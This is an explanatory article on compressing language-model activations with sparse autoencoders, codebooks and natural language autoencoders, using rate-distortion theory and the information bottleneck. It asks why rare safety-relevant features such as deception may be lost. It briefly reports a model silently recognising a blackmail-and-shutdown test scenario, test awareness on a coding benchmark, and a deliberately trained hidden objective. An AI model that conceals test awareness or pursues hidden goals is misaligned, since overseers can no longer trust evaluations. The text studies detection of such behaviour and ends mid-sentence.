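# Compressing neural network activations into few codes: when it reveals and when it hides safety-relevant features

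## Activations, features and what it means to compress them

A neural network such as a language model turns its input into an output through many steps, and after each step its working state is a long list of numbers that people cannot read directly. Interpretability is the study of what networks compute internally and why they behave as they do. Some of its methods replace each list with a much shorter description, such as an entry from a fixed catalogue, a handful of active units from a large dictionary, or a passage of English. A person who reads the description may learn what the network is representing at that moment, including things its output does not show.

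Any short description of a network's activations leaves something out, and what is lost depends on the method. This matters for AI safety because a property such as deception may occur rarely, or may make up only a small part of the network's state when it does occur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists hidden intents that don't show in a model's output among the problems that most require researchers to look inside the network.

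### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. An activation is the vector a layer produces for one token or input.

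Transformer layers add to what came before instead of overwriting it. The running total has been known as the residual stream since Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel between layers. For one token, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the attention module and the MLP in layer $k$. Anything that one layer passes to a later one travels through this sum. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, which is few for the traffic it carries. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons (its individual computing units) as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer the neurons that have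 already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the network's state that an activation represents, such as "this text is in French". Features are usually represented as directions. When the property is present, the activation shifts along a particular vector, and the size of the shift reflects how strongly the property holds. If several features are present, their shifts add up. This linear picture is a hypothesis with considerable support, but Barez and colleagues also allow for features that lie on curved surfaces. They further require that changing a feature should change the behaviour associated with it.

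Most neurons in language models do not represent a single feature. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact analysis of the smallest instructive case, which has three features in two dimensions. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length one, and the three arrows start at the same point, 120 degrees apart. A feature is either absent or present with some positive strength, and the activation is the sum of the arrows, each scaled by its feature's strength. The readout measures how far the activation lies along each arrow and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with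 strength $t$, the measurements are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, which ReLU turns into the correct strengths of $t$, 0 and 0. If two features are present at strength 1, the measurements are ½, ½ and −1, so the readout identifies the right pair but halves their strengths. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is present, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

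The arrangement works only because features are usually absent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. "Importance" here is a feature's weight in the training loss, the error that training reduces. A feature that does little to lower the loss may never enter the activation, in which case no method of describing the activation will find it.

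Superposition is itself a form of lossy compression, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. An interpretability researcher who compresses an activation is therefore compressing information that the network has already compressed, and can lose features that the network kept.

### Three compressors

A vector quantiser has a codebook, a finite list of vectors called codes. It encodes an activation as the index numbers of the codes most similar to it, then approximates the activation as the sum of those codes. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) measures similarity by the angle between vectors and keeps the $k$ best matches. It does not store a strength for each match, so a code is either on or off.

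A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also starts from an activation, but computes one number for each vector in a learned dictionary and sets nearly all of these numbers to zero. Its code specifies which dictionary vectors remain active and how strongly, and its output is the sum of those vectors weighted by their strengths. The dictionary usually has more vectors than the activation has dimensions, so the compression comes from having few active at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition in *Position* that a single sentence contains very few of the vast number of concepts that a whole corpus may span.

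A text bottleneck compresses an activation into prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other uses only that description to produce a vector as close as possible to the original. An SAE's dictionary needs labels after training, whereas *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an NLA as using English in place of the code.

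Two quantities describe any such scheme. The first is the rate, which is the length of the description. For a quantiser, the natural unit is the bit, and picking one entry from a codebook of 10,000 takes about 13 bits. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small network with a codebook of that size on a layer of 128 numbers. Storing those numbers directly would take 512 bits, even at a coarse four bits each. For an SAE, researchers usually count the average number of active units, known as L0, and ignore the bits needed to transmit their strengths. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens per activation, so its rate is far higher than that of a single codebook entry, and comparisons between compressors that ignore this difference can mislead.

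The distortion is the error that remains after decoding, usually the squared distance between the original and the reconstructed activation, averaged over a body of data. Many papers rescale it to the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{mean squared error of always guessing the average activation}}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The rate–distortion function gives the lowest rate that achieves a given distortion. Squared distance doesn't depend on meaning, so an error of a given length counts the same whether the lost component represented the presence of a comma or of a lie.

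### Safety-relevant features and why they are hard to see

Deception is the clearest example of a safety-relevant feature. In deception, the network outputs a misleading statement while its activations represent that statement as false. Harmful intent is the aim of causing harm, either in a user's request or in the course of action the network is generating.

A less obvious concern is that a model may recognise a test without saying so. If it behaves well only when its activations represent the situation as a test, its behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the NLA research by the AI company Anthropic, describes a simulation in which the company's model Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In some runs Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's description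 of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

A hidden objective is a goal that drives a model's behaviour but doesn't appear in the model's explanations of that behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a single hidden objective behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. It is doubtful that something as broad as an objective occupies one direction in the model's activations. Researchers have found a direction that steers refusal, but even there, Barez and colleagues caution that the direction may not be the whole representation.

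Such a feature can be hard to see because it is rare, meaning it is active on a very small share of the data that researchers fitted the compressor to. Rarity depends on the choice of data. Using NLAs, Anthropic found signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of the ordinary conversations it checked. A compressor fitted to ordinary conversations would have few examples of the feature to learn from, even though it is common in the setting where safety researchers most need to detect it.

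A feature can also contribute only a small component to the activation at the tokens where it is present. The component's size is a poor guide to its influence, because a later layer can multiply it by a large weight. Tamkin and colleagues mention a similar, earlier speculation that weakly active neurons "smuggle" important information across layers even when many neurons look interpretable.

Rare activity and weak activity are easy to confuse because some statistics combine them. Bereska and colleagues measure an SAE unit's share of all activity, added up over a data set. By that measure, a unit that is active at strength 10 on one token in 10,000 counts the same as a unit that is active at strength 0.001 on every token. A safety monitor would have a fair chance of detecting the first unit if it checked the right token, but it might never distinguish the second from noise.

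Finally, the compressor may keep the feature without anyone having labelled its code. SAE units come without names, so a researcher or a language model has to compare texts on which a unit is strongly active with texts on which it is not, then propose a concept that fits. Peng and colleagues treat this as a separate challenge from training the SAE, and there are too many units for people to label by hand. A unit that tracks deception could be active throughout a transcript under the label "formal dialogue", or under no label. Some concepts may also lack any natural human description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list both unpredictable gaps in coverage and sometimes difficult interpretation among the drawbacks of SAEs. These problems need different fixes, because labelling cannot recover a feature that the compressor has dropped and a larger dictionary does not explain an unlabelled code.

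### Containing information and exposing it

Researchers commonly test whether an activation or code carries a given property by training a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the property from the activation or code. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term. Each of its linear probes multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into probabilities. Training a probe does not change the network.

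Probes gave them a result that looks paradoxical. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels chose the wrong class 99% of the time, and the error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% near the output. Yet each layer computes its activation from the layer before, so no layer can hold more information about the image than its predecessor. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

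$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let $X$ be a property such as deception, $Y$ an activation, and $Z$ a code computed from that activation. The code cannot contain more information about deception than the activation does. This holds for an NLA too, however much general knowledge its language models bring to the task.

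Information in this sense is a weak standard, because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the information in the photograph, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from them.

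Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, for example all linear ones. The usable information that $X$ carries about $Y$ is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the smallest average prediction error, measured as log loss, that any member of the family achieves when given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same without $X$. If the family includes every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality applies. For a restricted family the inequality fails, and computation can increase usable information. Decrypting a message is the standard example. The plain text contains nothing that the encrypted text lacks,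 but a reader without the means to break the code can use only the plain text. *Data Checklist* (2024) states the reconciliation briefly: a transformation of the data creates no information and can make existing information more usable.

A code can expose a feature in the weak sense of containing some trace of it, or in the stronger sense of putting it where a person or a simple classifier can pick it up. Extending an example from Shi and colleagues shows how compression can help in the stronger sense and also do damage. Suppose a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two features, each independently present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0). A linear probe on $h$ recovers exactly half of the variance of either feature, however small $p$ is. A two-unit SAE would rewrite $h$ as two numbers, its positive part and its negative part. For $p = 0.01$, a linear probe on this code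 recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, although the code contains no information that $h$ did not. Dropping the negative part makes the code shorter. The probe then still recovers about 99% of the variance of the first feature, but only about 0.01% of the variance of the second, compared with 50% from the raw activation, and no other decoder can recover more from the shortened code.

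Probe scores are easy to misread for the same reason. A feature can be present even when a linear probe for it scores low, since a nonlinear probe might recover it almost perfectly. The network also may not use a feature that a linear probe detects with a high score.

The value of a compressed code also depends on what its user already knows. Someone with labelled examples of deception can train a probe on the raw activation and has no obvious need for a compressed code, which can only lose information. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective but has no idea what it might be has no labelled examples to train a probe on, and needs a readable list of candidates. Peng and colleagues argue similarly that SAEs may do worse than simpler tools on concepts a researcher can name beforehand, and are most valuable for discovering concepts nobody thought to name. The list helps the auditor only if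 it includes the relevant feature, so it matters which features a given compressor makes easier to use and which it loses.

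## Why an efficient code drops rare features

A compressor with a limited budget has to leave something out. If it minimizes only average error, it does best to drop the features whose loss adds least to that average, and losing a feature that is almost never present adds almost nothing. How much this disadvantages rare features depends on what the budget limits, such as the length of each description or the number of different items that descriptions can draw on. Rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, quantifies this difference.

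### The rate–distortion function

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, considered a source that emits random values and a decoder that may reproduce them with an average error of at most $D$. An encoder turns a long block of $n$ values into $nR$ bits, and the decoder turns the bits back into $n$ approximate values. The rate–distortion function is the smallest $R$ that makes this possible:

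$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})] \le D} I(X;\hat{X}).$$

Here $X$ is the original value, $\hat{X}$ its reconstruction, $d$ the error measure and $I$ mutual information. The minimum is taken over all the ways $\hat{X}$ could depend on $X$, including random ones. No code can use fewer bits than this minimum, and codes for long enough blocks can come arbitrarily close to it. The minimum depends only on the probabilities of the values and the error measure.

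For a Gaussian source with variance $\sigma^2$ and squared error, the function has a simple form:

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{for } D \le \sigma^2, \qquad R(D) = 0 \quad \text{for } D > \sigma^2.$$

Each additional bit divides the error by four. Once the permitted error reaches the variance, the code needs no bits, because the decoder can output the mean every time.

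### Reverse water-filling

An activation has many components. Suppose they are independent Gaussians with variances $\sigma_i^2$, and the aim is to use as few bits as possible for a given total error. When a component has remaining error $D_i$, a little extra rate lowers that error by about $1.4 D_i$ per bit, so bits should go wherever the remaining error is largest. The process ends with the same error $\theta$ in every component that received bits:

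$$D_i = \min(\theta, \sigma_i^2), \qquad R = \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right).$$

This solution is called reverse water-filling, and $\theta$ is the water level. A component whose variance is at or below the level gets zero bits. With variances of 16, 4, 1 and ¼ and a water level of 1, the four components get 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits. The reconstruction recovers 85% of the total variance but omits half of the components. If the components are correlated, the same rule applies along the principal components, which are the uncorrelated directions found by rotating the data.

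A feature of length 1 that is present with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is close to $p$ when $p$ is small. If a one-in-a-million feature were a Gaussian component, an efficient code would give it no bits until the error in every other component had fallen to a millionth.

That prediction is too pessimistic, because a feature that is nearly always zero is not Gaussian. As Weidmann and Vetterli (2012) explain in *Rate Distortion Behavior of Sparse Sources*, water-filling chooses which components to describe in advance, using only their variances, and describes the same ones for every sample. A code for sparse data can choose different components for each sample, but must then use some bits to record which ones it chose. SAEs also make a new choice for each activation, so water-filling is only a guide to what they keep.

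Chang (2009), in *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences*, puts bounds on the cost. In this model a value is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise comes from a Gaussian with variance 1. Writing $R_G$ for the Gaussian function with variance 1, and $H(p)$ for the entropy of an event with probability $p$,

$$p\,R_G(D/p) \;\le\; R(D) \;\le\; H(p) + p\,R_G(D/p).$$

The upper bound comes from a two-step code that records the exact positions of the non-zero values, then their approximate sizes. The lower bound comes from assuming that the decoder already knows the positions. Chang's main result is a tighter lower bound, which nearly meets the upper one when non-zero values are rare and the permitted error is small, so the bits used to record positions are almost unavoidable in that case.

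The two-step code still needs far fewer bits than a Gaussian source with the same variance. If $p = 0.01$ and the permitted error is a quarter of the variance, the Gaussian source needs 1 bit per sample, while the two-step code needs at most 0.091 bits. Nearly nine-tenths of those 0.091 bits encode when the value is present, and the rest encode how large it is.

### What a rare feature costs in bits

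The simplest rare feature is either on, adding a fixed vector of squared length 1 to the activation, or off. A decoder that never hears about the feature treats it as off, which produces a squared error of 1 whenever it is on and an average error of $p$. Signalling the feature on every token costs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token. For $p = 0.01$ this is 0.081 bits per token, or about 8 bits for each occurrence. For $p = 0.000001$ it is 0.0000214 bits per token, or about 21 bits per occurrence.

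A code can use less than one bit per token because it describes long stretches of text together. In a stretch of a million tokens, about 20 bits give the position of one occurrence, and another bit or so covers the uncertainty about how many occurrences there are. In general, the code uses close to $\log_2(1/p) + 1.44$ bits per occurrence, so a feature that is ten times rarer needs only 3.3 more bits each time it appears.

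| | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.000001$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error if the code omits the feature | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10,000 |
| Bits per token to signal it | 0.081 | 0.0000214 | 3,780 |
| Error saved per bit | 0.124 | 0.047 | 2.6 |
| Error saved per dictionary slot | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10,000 |

Each bit spent on the rarer feature removes less error, but only by a factor of 2.6. At water level $\theta$, one more bit spent on ordinary Gaussian components removes about $1.4\theta$ of error, so an ideal code should begin to signal the one-in-a-million feature when $\theta$ falls to about 0.034. Treating the feature as Gaussian gave a much lower threshold of 0.000001. If the ordinary components have variance 1, a $\theta$ of 0.034 corresponds to an FVE of about 0.97, compared with 0.91 for the one-in-a-hundred feature.

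A code can also record some occurrences of a rare feature and drop the rest. Weidmann and Vetterli measure error as the share of values that the decoder gets wrong, and show that $R(D)$ is then almost a straight line for a sparse on/off source. A code with half the necessary bits can list about half the occurrences. Someone searching for deception would be much better off with a record of half the instances than with none.

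### What a rare feature costs in slots

Practical compressors usually have a fixed number of slots rather than an ideal variable-length code. The slots are codebook entries in a vector quantiser and dictionary vectors in an SAE. A slot for a feature that is on with probability $p$ saves an average error of $p$ times the feature's squared length. A slot for the one-in-a-million feature therefore saves 1/10,000 as much error as a slot for the one-in-a-hundred feature, as the last row of the table shows. The limit on slots excludes rare features much more than the limit on bits does.

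*Lagrangian Vector Quantization With Combined Entropy and Codebook Size Constraints* (Gray, Linder and Gill, 2008) studies codes subject to both kinds of limit. One limit is on the entropy of the output, which is the average length of an ideal variable-length label. The other is on the logarithm of the number of entries, which is the length of each label when all labels are equally long. A codebook with 1,024 entries needs ten-bit labels of equal length, and adding one more entry lengthens every label to eleven bits. With variable-length labels, if only one activation in a million uses the extra entry, it adds at most 0.0000214 bits to the average length.

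When only entropy is limited, the best codebook may even be infinite. Gyorgy, Linder and colleagues show in *Do optimal entropy-constrained quantizers have a finite or infinite number of codewords?* that this depends on how heavy the tail of the source distribution is. But Gray and colleagues find that with even a very small penalty on the number of entries, the logarithm of the codebook size exceeds the entropy by at most a constant, for data spread evenly over a cube and at high rates. Many rarely used entries would widen that gap, so even a slight penalty on size limits their number. Activations are not spread evenly over a cube, so the result is only suggestive for them.

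One practical reason to limit slots is that each entry takes up storage and the compressor has to learn it. A dictionary vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits. Over a billion tokens, a feature with $p = 0.01$ occurs ten million times, so storage adds less than a hundredth of a bit per occurrence. A one-in-a-million feature occurs a thousand times, so storage adds about 66 bits per occurrence, about three times the number of bits needed to signal it.

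Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, apply the slot argument to SAEs. They treat training as the problem of dividing $N$ dictionary vectors among the features in the data. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and its average loss when present is $L_i(n_i)$ after it receives $n_i$ vectors, the best division minimises

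$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

For on/off features of length 1, the loss is 1 without a vector and $\lambda$ with one, where $\lambda$ is the training penalty for having a unit active. A vector for feature $i$ therefore reduces the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best SAE gives one vector to each of the $N$ most frequent features and none to the rest. Michaud and colleagues note that this ordering roughly agrees with what earlier researchers observed in large SAEs. In a related toy model, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, 2026) also find that each omitted concept adds its probability to the error, and they show that limiting codes to one concept per unit can increase the rate or error.

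The factor $p_i$ multiplies both the saving and the penalty, because a unit incurs the penalty only when it is active. Penalising active units therefore doesn't put rare features at a disadvantage. The disadvantage comes from the dictionary's width. This derivation assumes that features lie at right angles and that each vector represents one feature, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate both assumptions.

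The dictionary width needed to reach rarer features depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked the units of three SAEs by how often they were active on 100,000 tokens of new text. In the middle of the ranking, frequency was roughly proportional to rank raised to a power between −1.0 and −1.2. If features in the network followed the same law, reaching features 10,000 times rarer would take a dictionary about 2,200 to 10,000 times as wide. The rarest units were active even less often than the law predicts. But the study measured only units that the SAEs had already learned, and 100,000 tokens are too few to measure a one-in-a-million frequency.

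Extra width may not go to rare features. Some features vary along a curve or surface (a manifold) rather than being simply on or off. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that they could keep lowering their loss by covering the circle with more vectors, each active on a shorter arc. If a common feature varies in this way, covering it more finely can lower the average loss more than adding a rare feature would. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature behaved like this, an SAE with 100 million vectors found only 3 million features.

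Whether this happens in practice is unknown. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra vectors much sooner. If real features have that geometry, the effect may be small. Still, the simulation shows that width alone is weak evidence of coverage, since a dictionary with millions of entries may represent far fewer features.

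### Changing the error measure

All of these results depend on the use of average squared error. An interpretability researcher who cares more about some features than others can use a different measure. The simplest change multiplies the error on each feature by a weight $w_i$:

$$D_w = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\,\|f_i - \hat{f}_i\|^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the activation and $\hat{f}_i$ is its reconstruction. The effect is the same as multiplying the feature's squared length by $w_i$. Under water-filling, a component gets bits when $w_i\sigma_i^2$ exceeds the water level. With limited slots, the one-in-a-million feature needs a weight of 10,000 to match the one-in-a-hundred feature. With an ideal code limited only in bits, a weight of 2.6 is enough.

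One objection to weighting a dangerous feature is that you must already know what the feature is. This objection is strong when the weight applies to a direction in activation space, because anyone who knows the direction doesn't need the compressor.

Superposition makes matters worse, because a weight on one direction also raises the value of every feature that overlaps it. Suppose a common feature with $p = 0.01$ has a cosine of only 0.1 with the dangerous direction, and researchers multiply squared error along that direction by 10,000. This raises the value of a slot for the dangerous feature from 0.000001 to 0.01, but it also raises the value of a slot for the common feature from 0.01 to about 1. The common feature's slot is still a hundred times more valuable, even though the weight was meant to favour only the dangerous feature.

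Weighting the data requires less knowledge, because researchers need to know only where the feature is frequent. Fitting the compressor to that text raises $p$ itself. For example, Anthropic found signs of test awareness far more often on coding problems than in ordinary conversations. If the feature's frequency per token follows the same pattern, moving from the conversations to the coding problems would make a slot for it more than 26 times as valuable. The move would also help capture unnamed features that occur in the same setting, but it would not help with a hidden objective if the auditor had no idea which inputs bring it out.

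*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) takes the data-based approach by fine-tuning SAEs on text from a chosen subdomain. Ordinary training still favours the most frequent concepts within that subdomain, so the paper proposes shifting the training objective from the average loss towards the largest loss.

Limiting the largest error requires no knowledge of the feature. In the on/off example, suppose the squared error may not exceed 0.2 on any token. Omitting the feature produces an error of 1 whenever it is on, so the code has to signal it, whether it appears once in a hundred tokens or once in a million. A limit of 0.25 would be too loose, because a decoder could meet it with no signal by always adding half of the feature's vector. A codebook enforces this kind of limit if it adds a new entry whenever an activation lies too far from all existing entries.

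A limit on the largest error adds few bits, because signalling a feature still takes $H(p)$ bits. But it can require many more slots. Every feature long enough to break the limit if dropped needs a slot, whether it represents an obscure typographical symbol or a sign of deception. When there are too few slots, a compressor that minimises the largest error keeps the longest features instead of the most frequent ones. It will still drop a dangerous feature that contributes little to the activation.

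A limit on error that holds only with high probability can still let a code drop rare features. Information theorists often require only that the chance of exceeding the permitted error shrink to zero as blocks grow longer. Chang points out that a code can meet this requirement and still do so badly on a vanishingly rare set of inputs that its average error is at least twice the permitted amount. Likewise, an SAE that reconstructs 99.9% of tokens accurately could miss a one-in-a-million feature every time it occurs.

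*Decoding Dark Matter* approximates the worst case with tilted empirical risk minimisation, a training method that gives extra weight to examples with large losses. In its standard form, the method replaces the average of the losses $\ell$ with

$$L_t = \frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{t\ell}\right].$$

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as the tilt $t$ approaches zero, and the largest loss as $t$ grows. The on/off feature shows how strong the tilt has to be. Suppose the code reconstructs everything else perfectly, so the loss is 1 when the omitted feature is on and 0 otherwise. With $t = 13.8$, omitting the one-in-a-hundred feature gives a tilted loss of 0.67, and omitting the one-in-a-million feature gives 0.05. The ratio between the two losses is 13, compared with 10,000 under the ordinary average.

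Tilting partly answers the objection about advance knowledge, because it gives more weight to whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, and nobody has to name it first. *Decoding Dark Matter* reports that tilting covers frequent and rare concepts more evenly, with some loss of precision. Ordinary training produces more specialised units, which allow finer control over concepts, but it may miss the rare ones.

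The tilt can emphasise a feature's loss only in batches that contain the feature, and a training batch of 4,096 tokens has only a 0.4% chance of containing a one-in-a-million feature. Corrupted text may also produce large losses, and the tilt emphasises these whether or not they matter for safety. The method is most promising when combined with data chosen so that the feature is uncommon but not vanishingly rare.

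### One compression inside another

Bereska and colleagues describe the network's own lossy compression and the interpreter's as nested rate–distortion problems. For the network, with input $X$, activation $H$, correct output $Y$ and later layers $f$, the problem is

$$R_{\text{NN}}(D) = \min_{p(h\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(Y, f(H))] \le D} I(X;H).$$

The width of the layer limits how much information $H$ can carry, and distortion is the loss of performance on the task. For the interpreter's SAE, which turns $H$ into a code $Z$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat{H}$, it is

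$$R_{\text{SAE}}(D) = \min_{p(z\mid h)\,:\;\mathbb{E}\|H - \hat{H}\|^2 \le D} \mathbb{E}\|Z\|_1.$$

The rate in this case is $\|Z\|_1$, the total strength of the active units, and not a number of bits.

The two problems use different error measures, so dropping a small component that the network's task depends on can greatly increase the error in the first problem while barely changing the SAE's squared error. The training data can also differ, so a feature may be frequent in the data used to train the network but rare in the data the interpreter uses.

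To measure the network's compression, Bereska and colleagues estimate how many features a layer represents and compare the estimate with its number of neurons. The estimate starts from each SAE unit's share of all activity, $p_i$, which is not the probability of occurrence in the earlier examples. The number of effective features $F$ and the degree of superposition $\psi$ are then

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N},$$

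where $N$ is the number of neurons. If 1,000 units have equal shares, $F$ is 1,000. If ten of them account for 90% of the activity and the other 990 divide the remaining 10% equally, $F$ is only about 22. Bereska and colleagues count a layer as being in superposition when $\psi$ is above 1.

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 known features into five neurons. The $\psi$ values they obtained with SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 SAE units were active at least once. The paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in its text and 10,000 in a caption, which put $\psi$ at roughly 11 or 20. They advise using the measure for comparisons and not as a literal count, because the result changes with the size and training of the SAE.

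The measure has the same bias against rare features as the compressors do. If a network had 5,600 effective features, adding a unit with a millionth of all activity would raise $F$ by only about 0.03, so the network could gain or lose a rare deception feature with no visible change in $F$.

Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test a hypothesis about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had proposed that superposition makes networks vulnerable to these inputs, because overlapping features interfere and an attacker could exploit the interference. If so, adversarial training, which trains a network on such examples, should reduce superposition.

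Bereska and colleagues trained image classifiers of several sizes against attacks of increasing strength, and found that the effect on the number of effective features depended on the task and the network's size. On tasks with two classes, the number rose to as much as twice its starting value. On tasks with ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops in early layers. Networks with a single layer of eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in deep layers increased up to fourfold.

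Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads networks with spare capacity to add defensive features and networks short of capacity to keep fewer features. Their data contradict the claim that robustness always requires less superposition, but support the capacity explanation less strongly because some results don't fit it. In some networks, for instance, moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting value. The experiments also varied the training and measured superposition, but didn't change superposition directly to test its effect on vulnerability. The classifiers were small, and whether large language models behave the same way is untested.

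## How the choice of what to predict decides what is kept

Weighting some errors more than others can protect a rare feature, but a researcher still has to choose the weights. The information bottleneck derives them from a relevance variable, which is something the researcher chooses for the code to help predict, such as the next token or a harm label. The more a distinction between two activations improves this prediction, the more it is worth keeping. With the same activations and budget, a code can lose a deceptive state under one relevance variable and keep that state and little else under another.

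### Deriving the error measure

Rate–distortion theory takes the error measure as given, although the measure determines which features matter. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek developed the information bottleneck in response, objecting in *The information bottleneck method* (1999) that an arbitrary choice of measure is "an arbitrary feature selection". Their main example was speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and is enough for a listener who wants only the words, but it leaves out much of what a listener needs to identify the speaker.

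Let $X$ be an activation, $T$ its code and $Y$ the relevance variable. The bottleneck chooses the probability of each code given each activation so as to minimise

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term is the rate, the number of bits the code carries about the activation $X$. The second is the number of bits the code carries about $Y$, multiplied by $\beta$, so one bit of prediction counts as much as $\beta$ bits of description. At $\beta = 0$ every activation gets the same code, and as $\beta$ grows the code keeps finer distinctions. The code can't carry more bits about $Y$ than about $X$, by the data-processing inequality, so when $\beta$ is at most 1, no code does better than giving every activation the same one.

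This is a rate–distortion problem in disguise. The information about $Y$ that the code loses is

$$I(X;Y) - I(T;Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t)\big)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the prediction of $Y$ from the code is than the prediction from the activation. The data fix $I(X;Y)$, so minimising the bottleneck objective is the same as minimising the rate plus $\beta$ times this average divergence. The divergence takes the place that squared error had before, and it follows from the choice of $Y$. It also depends on which activations share a code, so Tishby and colleagues find solutions by updating the assignments and the predictions in turn.

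The distance between activations no longer matters. If two activations give identical predictions of $Y$, the optimal code treats them identically at every $\beta$, however far apart they are. The size of a component doesn't matter either. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, point out that squeezing the data along one direction leaves the extracted features unchanged. A squared-error code would drop a feature that makes up a small part of the activation, but the optimal code here can keep that feature if it predicts $Y$.

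### Hard assignments

The original method allows random codes, so the same activation may receive different codes on different occasions. A codebook normally gives it the same entry every time. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, obtained fixed assignments by changing the rate to the entropy of the code:

$$H(T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The average label length, $H(T)$, exceeds $I(X;T)$ by the randomness of the assignment, which the original objective doesn't penalise. Tishby and colleagues had remarked that the entropy of the codebook is not normally the quantity to minimise. Strouse and Schwab reply that it is the natural quantity to minimise when the goal is to store a representation rather than transmit it.

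Their solution gives each activation the code that maximises

$$\log_2 q(t) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t)\big),$$

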